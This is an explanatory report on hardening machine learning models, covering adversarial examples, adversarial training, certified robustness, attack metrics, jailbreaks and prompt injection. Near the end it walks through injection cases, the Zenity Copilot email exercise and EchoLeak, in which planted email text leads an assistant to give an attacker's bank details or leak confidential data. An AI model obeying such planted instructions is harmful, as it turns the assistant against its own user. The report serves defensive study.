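# Hardening machine learning models against manipulation and misuse, from image classifiers to generative AI

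## What hardening a model means and how it is measured

Hardening a machine learning model means changing the model, or the filters that run beside it, so that hostile inputs do not cause it to make mistakes and hostile users do not get harmful help from it. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, uses the term only for "predictive" models, which sort or score things. It calls the equivalent work on generative models guardrails (controls around the model) and alignment (training that shapes what the model produces). The wider definition is more practical because all of these defences have to withstand people who are looking for a way round them and keep the system useful for everyone else.

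### Models, weights and training

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights or parameters. An input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, enters as a list of numbers, which successive layers of arithmetic transform into an output. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The intermediate results that the layers produce for a particular input are called activations. The computer already calculates these on every run, so searching them for signs of an attack takes little extra computation.

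A classifier chooses among labels that its designers fixed in advance, such as "spam" and "not spam" or "stop sign" and "speed limit sign". A generative model produces new text, images or sound. A language model, the kind behind chat assistants, typically writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It estimates which tokens could come next, picks one, and repeats the step with the longer text. The pick usually involves chance, so the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request another time.

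Training sets a model's weights. In the simplest case, the training program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across an enormous number of examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual sequence for language models, which starts with pre-training on large quantities of internet text. Pre-training gives the model its general abilities, including some the developer does not want. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material and can teach the model to act as an assistant and to refuse certain requests. Refusal is therefore added late, to a model that may still have the unwanted abilities, and more fine-tuning can remove it.

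### Manipulation and misuse

Manipulation occurs when a third party makes a model act against its user or owner. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes a 2022 case in which phishing websites used altered brand logos to get past an image classifier that looked for imitations of known brands, although other parts of the same detection system caught them. Such a logo is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Generative models can be manipulated through plain language. In an August 2024 exercise, also in ATLAS, researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to find among a user's messages. If the user asked for a supplier's bank details before a transfer, the assistant would give the attacker's account instead.

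In misuse, the user is the adversary. For example, a user may try to get a chat model to help with a phishing site when the developer wants it to refuse. The harm falls mostly on people outside the conversation. Vassilev and colleagues class manipulation as an "integrity violation" and misuse as "misuse enablement", a category they add only for generative AI.

Defences against manipulation can rely on the user, who can confirm a payment before it goes out. The system can also give the user's instructions priority over text from a web page or an email. Neither measure helps against misuse, because the attack comes through the user's own instructions, which the model is supposed to follow.

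Each of the two situations has its own term. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, such as the Copilot email, someone plants instructions in text that a model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer.

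Published sources use these terms less consistently, especially "direct prompt injection". OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has treated jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, and calls an injection direct when the user's own input alters the model's behaviour. That wording predates the August 2026 edition of its risk list, which still ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, equate direct injection with jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues define direct injection more narrowly, as a case where the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones from the application's designer and override them, but elsewhere in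 the same document they use the term for jailbreaks generally. A claim that a product "resists prompt injection" can therefore refer to jailbreaking or to text planted by someone other than the user. In what follows, prompt injection always means the latter.

### What the attacker has

Many attackers can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as any customer can. Security researchers call this black-box access. With some services, this access can include the probabilities behind an answer, which help an attacker search for inputs that work. Someone who plants a prompt injection may never query the model and needs only to control a document or web page that it will later process.

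Knowing the defence gives an attacker a further advantage. An adaptive attacker has this knowledge and adjusts the attack to it. Developers have good reason to assume such an attacker, because people have time to work out how a defence behaves when it stays in use for months, and because attacks that predate the defence are a weak test. Bayoumi and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for a weaker attacker who starts out not knowing the defence, sees only the replies, and may revise the prompt over ten attempts.

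Attackers are in the strongest position when they have the model's weights. They can then calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, and use this to search systematically for a successful attack. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and run it without the filters on the developer's servers. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks developed on an open-weight model sometimes transfer to closed ones.

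All the cases below concern attacks on a finished model. Attackers can also poison a model's training data or steal its weights, but those threats need different defences and are outside the scope of this report.

### Attack success, false positives and cost

Modern cryptography often relies on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Judgements about a model's security therefore depend heavily on how well it is tested.

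The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, whereas the published figures reflect the share of attack *goals* met. A goal is one harmful request, and researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each.

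Another model usually judges whether each attack succeeded, and its errors distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the first system looks clearly safer even though it is not. This can happen if the judge recognises 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, against 90% and 30% on the second. The test requests can be faulty too. Of ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities in one well-known benchmark, the same researchers found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

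A low attack success rate is not enough on its own, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore also measure false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks 1% of the harmless ones blocks about a hundred of them for every harmful request it could catch. These tests often use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which produce far higher false positive rates than ordinary traffic would, so the results are not comparable with rates from live use. Bayoumi and colleagues used 250 such prompts, and their two models refused 8% to 10% of them before anyone had added a defence.

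The third measure is how much computation a defence needs. The developer does any extra training up front, while a filter uses computation on every request. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defence in which the model, after writing an answer, rereads it in a fresh context and gives a one-word verdict on whether it is harmful. This adds one pass through the model per request, which takes much less computation than writing the answer. Their other layer, which adds markers and a reminder around the user's message, adds no measurable computation.

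### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.99. A hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

An attack with success probability *p* works at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 392, a number of attempts that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published experiment. A defence that cuts *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to just under 10%, but an attacker who makes about 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance.

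Bayoumi and colleagues measured the effect on two small open-weight models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 300 harmful requests. They first ran each request once from a fixed list, then let another language model write its own prompts, with up to ten attempts per request. Besides the layered defence, they tested a self-reminder, which tells the model to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting, which marks the user's message as data and tells the model to treat it that way.

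| Defence | Qwen: one attempt | Qwen: up to ten | Llama: one attempt | Llama: up to ten | Harmless prompts refused (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% / 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% / 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% / 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% / 25.6% |

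The results for the layered defence on Qwen show how much an attack's success rate depends on whether it is counted per request or per attempt. The attacker succeeded on 135 of 300 requests, or 45%. It used all ten attempts on each of the other 165, so at least 1,650 attempts failed, and the success rate per attempt was between 4.5% and 7.6%. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise that the defence stops more than nine in ten attempts, even though it fails on nearly half of the requests. For someone worried about a single dangerous answer, the rate per request is the more useful measure, together with the number of attempts behind it.

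The number of attempts can also change which defence looks better. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting are statistically indistinguishable after one attempt. After ten, spotlighting fails about twice as often as the self-reminder, though it refuses fewer harmless prompts. Most of the rise on Qwen seems to come from repetition alone. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies beat the layered defence on 41, while one that saw them beat it on 48.

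Real attempts are seldom independent in the way the formula requires. If each attempt independently had a 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on 64% of requests, well above the 45% that Bayoumi and colleagues found. A likely reason is that some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose two defences each face the same 100 harmful requests. Under the first, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. Under the second, one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Both have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt, but after a hundred attempts at each request, the first defence would have failed on about 63 requests and the second on only one.

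Chouldechova and colleagues observed this mechanism in Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. As they increased the randomness of its answers, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts climbed. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, and small chances add up over 49 attempts. They also gave the model plain harmful requests 50 times each, at high randomness and with no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, also with around 50 tries. The two results came from different judges, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is small enough to cast doubt on how much the jailbreak itself had contributed.

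Because repeated attempts help an attacker so much, a service can defend itself partly by making them harder. MITRE recommends limiting how many requests a user can send and how fast, and warns that people will try to evade the limits by rotating accounts. These limits do little against an attack that needs few requests, and they may not help at all when the attacker runs the model on their own machine.

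## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples

Image classifiers are the oldest and best-measured case of hardening. Because the possible labels are fixed, a tester can see at once whether an attack worked, without a second model to judge the answer. Most of the research uses three public collections of images. MNIST has small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

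### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network give an image *x* a chosen label *l*. The changed image had to satisfy *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, where *f* gives the network's label for an image, and every pixel had to stay in the valid range. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a large network, so they used a standard numerical search to approximate one. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a series of unrelated photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich".

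Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, the researchers added so much noise that people could barely read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The failures therefore occupy small regions close to ordinary images that a directed search finds easily but random sampling seldom hits.

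The altered images also caused errors in networks they were not made for. Images made for one small MNIST network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with half as many units per layer, while a larger amount of random noise caused no errors in it. Some altered images even caused errors in networks trained on entirely different images.

### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behavior is enough to make a model vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that even a simple linear classifier is vulnerable if its inputs have enough dimensions. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to the high non-linearity of deep networks.

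A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the sign of the total. For example, an image of four pixels might have brightness values 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier might have weights 2, −1, 1 and −2. The total is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5, so if positive means "cat", the classifier labels the image "cat".

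Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most *e*. The best attack lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full *e*. Every change lowers the score, so the total drop is *e* times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 6 here, so with *e* = 0.03 the score falls by 0.18, to 0.32, and the image is still classified as a "cat".

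With the same limit of 0.03 per number, an attacker can move the score much further on a realistic image because there are far more numbers to change. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. If every weight has a size of 1.5, the average in the small example, the attacker can move the score by 0.03 × 1.5 × 3,072, or about 138. Random changes of 0.03 up or down would typically move it by about 2.5, because they mostly cancel out.

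Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they allowed each pixel to change by 0.25. That is a large change, but MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. This near-linearity suggested a quick attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how the network's error would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The attacker then changes every pixel by a fixed amount, *e*, in whichever direction increases the error. On MNIST, this single step made one multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its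 wrong answers.

The attack took so little compute that Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training. They trained the network on an even mix of ordinary images and newly attacked ones, all correctly labeled. This method is called adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks made against it so that it learns to withstand them. The error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

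### Training against the worst case

A network that withstands a one-step attack may still fall to a more thorough one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on large one-step attacks learned to handle that narrow set of images and had no resistance to attacks with several steps. They proposed to fix the set of permitted changes first, and then to train against the worst change in that set. As a formula, the aim is to find

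min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the network's weights.
- *x* is an image and *y* its correct label. D is the population from which such pairs come, and E is the average over it.
- δ is the change that the attacker makes to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may choose from.
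- L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- ρ(θ) is therefore the average loss when every image comes with its worst permitted change.

The attacker solves the inner "max", and the defender solves the outer "min". For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that shifts each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8/255 and call it an ℓ∞ limit because it applies to the largest single change. For ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255.

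Nobody can check every change in S, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner problem with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller stride and a correction:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) ).

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, α is the size of a step, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Π is the projection, which moves any value that has gone beyond the limit back to the nearest permitted value. One round of training then goes as follows:

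1. The program takes a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It shifts each image to a random starting point within the permitted range.
3. It calculates the gradient and moves each colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It applies the projection. If a value was originally 100 and ε is 8, anything above 108 becomes 108 and anything below 92 becomes 92.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4. Mądry and colleagues used seven repetitions with α = 2 for CIFAR-10.
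6. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, still with their original labels, and goes on to the next batch.

Each round uses the network's current weights, so the attack changes as the network does. Developers have since applied the same loop to language models, altering prompts instead of pixels.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on it. PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss, because a better search might find a more damaging change. To test how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better.

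Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The second figure is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly when all of them are attacked. It scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, so testing with only that attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by more than ten points. The protection also depends on the limit chosen in training. On MNIST, where they trained with a limit of 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could slightly exceed it.

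Adversarial training needs much more computation than ordinary training because every PGD step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust networks also have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD assigned the same label to every image, although ordinary training taught them to classify well. On ImageNet, developers often save time by training with a weaker attack. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, were trained with only three PGD steps.

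### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences from the same period appeared stronger in published results and took less computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Their designers had presented all nine as secure against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them depended on making the gradient useless to an attacker.

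The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. Some defences insert an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others randomise the network or the input, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A third group passes the image through many rounds of processing, which makes the gradient vanishingly small or enormous. In each case PGD fails to find an adversarial example, even though the network still misclassifies images very close to the original.

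An adaptive attacker can work around all three defences, for example by estimating the gradient through a smooth approximation of the rounding step or averaging it over many random runs. The attacker can also avoid using the network's gradients, either by searching by trial and error or by transferring an attack from a similar network. Adversarial training has held up much better than these defences because it changes which images the network gets wrong.

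These failures led to a standard test, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses random search and needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. In Croce and Hein's tests, one of the attacks failed badly on some networks, but at least one of the others always worked. The settings are fixed so that developers cannot choose, even by accident, an attack that makes their defence look stronger than it is.

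RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published models. In its CIFAR-10 table, four defences score below 2% robust accuracy, although they classify 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly. The model from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, within two percentage points of their own measurement.

AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence, so it overestimates the robustness of some. RobustBench therefore also accepts stronger attacks submitted by others and lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in the activations of a trained network, reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, which would be the record. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the same network scores without MeanSparse, so the apparent improvement came from a weakness in the test.

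### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Networks that resist attack make more mistakes on unaltered images. One reason is that an ordinary classifier gains accuracy from many faint clues. Suppose that 1,000 colour values in an image are each, on average, 0.02 higher for cats than for dogs. Together, these values predict the label well, but an attacker who may change each one by 0.03 can reverse all of the differences. A robust network therefore has to ignore them and rely on stronger clues.

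*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of exactly the same design for CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has similar small images but 100 classes, the difference was 14 points, based on only ten models. These comparisons are approximate because the ordinary accuracies came from published papers and model collections, where training methods vary. The best ordinary classifiers of any design are further ahead, at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

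Larger networks and more data have given newer robust models higher accuracy than older ones on both unaltered and adversarial images. With the technology available at any given time, however, developers still have to choose between the two. MixedNUTS, a method on the leaderboard, blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. It classifies 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, 1.5 points more than the most robust model, but its robust accuracy of 69.71% is four points lower.

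Whether the loss of accuracy on unaltered images is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. An ordinary network might be right on 99.5% of unaltered images and always wrong under attack, while a robust one is right on 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of adversarial ones. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of the images it sees are adversarial, and few services face that many. However, this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and a mistake chosen by an attacker, such as letting a forged document through, may do far more harm than a typical one.

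### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can show that a network fails, but it cannot prove that no better attack exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) offered such a proof. Its method turns any classifier into a smoothed one, which makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and the developer chooses its standard deviation, σ.

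A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The moved cloud mostly overlaps the original, so the vote can only shift gradually. If the winning label had a large majority, it must still win after a small enough change, however the original classifier works.

With two classes, the guaranteed distance has a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Then no change shorter than

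*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. *R* is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, known as the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between the two labels is a flat surface at distance *d* from the image. A noisy copy stays on the right side with probability *p* = Φ(*d*/σ), so if *p* = 0.9, the boundary is at *d* = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9). Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary with the same *p* lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change.

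The guarantee has several limits:

- It concerns stability, not correctness. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, it can have a certificate for "dog".
- It covers changes up to a certain length and nothing else. Rotating an image slightly or sticking a bright patch on an object usually amounts to a much longer change.
- It applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network, used without the noise, is as vulnerable as before.
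- Nobody knows *p* exactly. The developer estimates a cautious lower bound from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

The radius is also small compared with the attacks above. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.64. If the change is spread evenly over the image, a radius of 0.64 allows about 3/255 per value. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, it allows less than 0.5/255 per value.

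A developer can certify a larger radius by raising σ, but heavier noise hides the content of the image and lowers accuracy. Taking more samples increases the radius only to a limited extent. Even if the network gives 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, which requires 100,000 runs, the developer can certify a radius of no more than about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes randomized smoothing beyond Gaussian noise, so that other kinds of noise give guarantees against other kinds of change. Later researchers have tried applying smoothing to the prompts of chat models.

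Researchers can also prove robustness under the ℓ∞ limit directly, by training a network whose worst case is easy to calculate. One such model on RobustBench, from 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half as many as the adversarially trained networks.

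### The best scores and the limits of scale

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a long way since the first PGD-trained networks, but more slowly in recent years. These are RobustBench's figures for selected models at a limit of 8/255:

| Year of publication | Main change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
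| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row shows the model by Bartoldson and colleagues, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed in first place in June 2026. It is 20 points less accurate under attack than on unaltered images, so an attacker can change its answer on about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right.

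Among the RobustBench models that Bunzel analysed, the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet is 62.12%, for a model that classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. That model uses MeanSparse, whose CIFAR-10 score fell under a stronger attack, so its true ImageNet score may be lower. Work outside that list has gone further by training on far more data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) improved on the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points by training a very large network on about a billion images from the web. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (ICCV 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, which is comparable with the RobustBench scores only if the attacker had the same limit of 4/255.

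More data and computation clearly help, so Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far this could go. They trained networks of different sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quantity and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images of perfect quality, it reduces to

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *L* is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. (The α here is a fitted constant, unrelated to the step size in PGD.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. *E* remains however large they get, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

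They estimate that reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their record model needed a little over 10²¹, so the estimate assumes that the fitted curve holds for nearly a billion times more computation. An extrapolation that long is uncertain, and better training methods could change it. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that developers will close the gap simply by spending more on the current approach.

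The researchers also investigated why the curve levels off below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify the 2,629 altered test images that the record model had misclassified. The humans got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the record model got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the attack had produced an image that looked like a different object, and most of the humans made the same mistake as the record model.

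Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the test itself. A change of 8/255 is often invisible in a large photograph, but it can alter what a 32-by-32-pixel picture shows when the attacker optimises it against a robust network. Without the invalid images, the record model scores 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points. The human participants were very few and came from the team itself, and both human figures depend on the assumption about the images the participants never saw.

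Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for that remaining difference. They took the set of all possible images that a network confidently labels as, say, a cat, and estimated its dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the images vary. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 to 20. For an ordinary network, the set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. It includes vast numbers of images that look like static to a person, and it fills so much of the space that any picture of a dog is very close to some image that the network labels as a cat.

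Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets had higher robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had a far higher dimension than real photographs do. The measured dimensions may be too high, because the method finds members of each set by starting from random static and adjusting it until the network is confident, and some of the randomness probably survives. That would affect all 18 networks, so it does not easily explain the differences between them. The results are still a correlation, and they do not show whether training a network to shrink these sets directly would make it more robust.

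## Why generative models face risks that classifiers do not

The defences that work best for image classifiers depend on conditions that generative models do not meet. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev et al.) therefore treats "predictive" and "generative" AI separately. It sorts attacks on each by the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls and the stage at which the attack happens. Attackers of both kinds of AI may aim to disrupt a service, cause wrong outputs or expose private information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse as a goal and "resource control" as a capability, meaning the attacker can alter documents or web pages that a model will read later.

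### Open-ended answers and unlimited prompts

Adversarial training with PGD needs a loss that a program can calculate and a set of permitted changes to search, and a chat model has neither. An article can have thousands of acceptable summaries, so there is no single correct output to compare with. There is also no formula for deciding whether an output is harmful.

The limit on the size of the change does not apply to generative models, for a separate reason. If someone swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so an attack on a classifier has to use an image that still shows a cat. A chat model should not explain how to build a weapon regardless of the prompt, so almost any text is a potential attack, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Researchers still need exceptions, because repeating harmful text supplied in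 the prompt does not show a new weakness in the model.

Searching for attacks is also harder. A pixel value can rise by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows whether that helps the attacker. Text is made of separate tokens with nothing in between, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try next. Rando and colleagues found that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst prompts, often through role-play or long conversations. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automated attacks usually fail on some requests even when the model has no defence. This weakens adversarial training, since a developer can only train a model against attacks that have been found.

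Randomised smoothing also loses most of its value, because its certificate covers only inputs within a certain distance of the original, and a jailbreak can be an entirely different text. SmoothLLM, an adaptation for chat models, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. Vassilev and colleagues note that this multiplies the computation and may lower the quality of the answers. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has some probability of an unwanted behaviour, however small, there are prompts that trigger it, which is discouraging for any defence based on training.

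### Correct answers that do harm

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the network gets the answer wrong, so greater accuracy under attack means greater security. A chat model can cause harm by answering correctly. If a user asks how to make a poison, a model that is better at chemistry can give more dangerous help. The developer has to train the model to withhold answers it could give, which is a different task from making it robustly correct. Passwords and other access controls do not solve the problem, because the attacker may be a paying customer who is authorized to use the service.

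Deciding what to withhold is hardest when the help is dual use, meaning it serves defenders or researchers as well as attackers. A request to find the flaws in a program could come from an engineer who wants to repair them or an intruder who wants to use them to break in. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that defenders adopt AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, partly because attackers will misuse generative models to find them too.

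Dual use defeats the classical approach of detecting and blocking hostile inputs. Suppose 100 people send an identical request and one intends harm. A filter that uses only the request must block all 100 or none, however well it is trained. The developer can bring in other information, such as a verified identity or account history, but then security depends on judging users as well as text. This difficulty was central to the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

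### Instructions and data in one stream

Training fixes an image classifier's task, so an altered picture can change the label but not the task. A language model, however, gets its task from the text it receives. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents enter as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that format guarantees that the model will treat a sentence in a document as information rather than a command.

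Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types part of a database command into an ordinary form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. An ordinary language model has no such separation, and a program cannot check natural language against a strict format as it can check a date or an account number. SecAlign, a training method, and CaMeL, a system design, both try to separate instructions from data.

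EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, is a real example of the problem. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how it worked, drawing on research by Aim Labs, which discovered it. An outsider could send an employee what read like an ordinary business email but contained instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow those instructions. Its reply then included a web address containing confidential information. The employee's software loaded the address automatically, which sent the information to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

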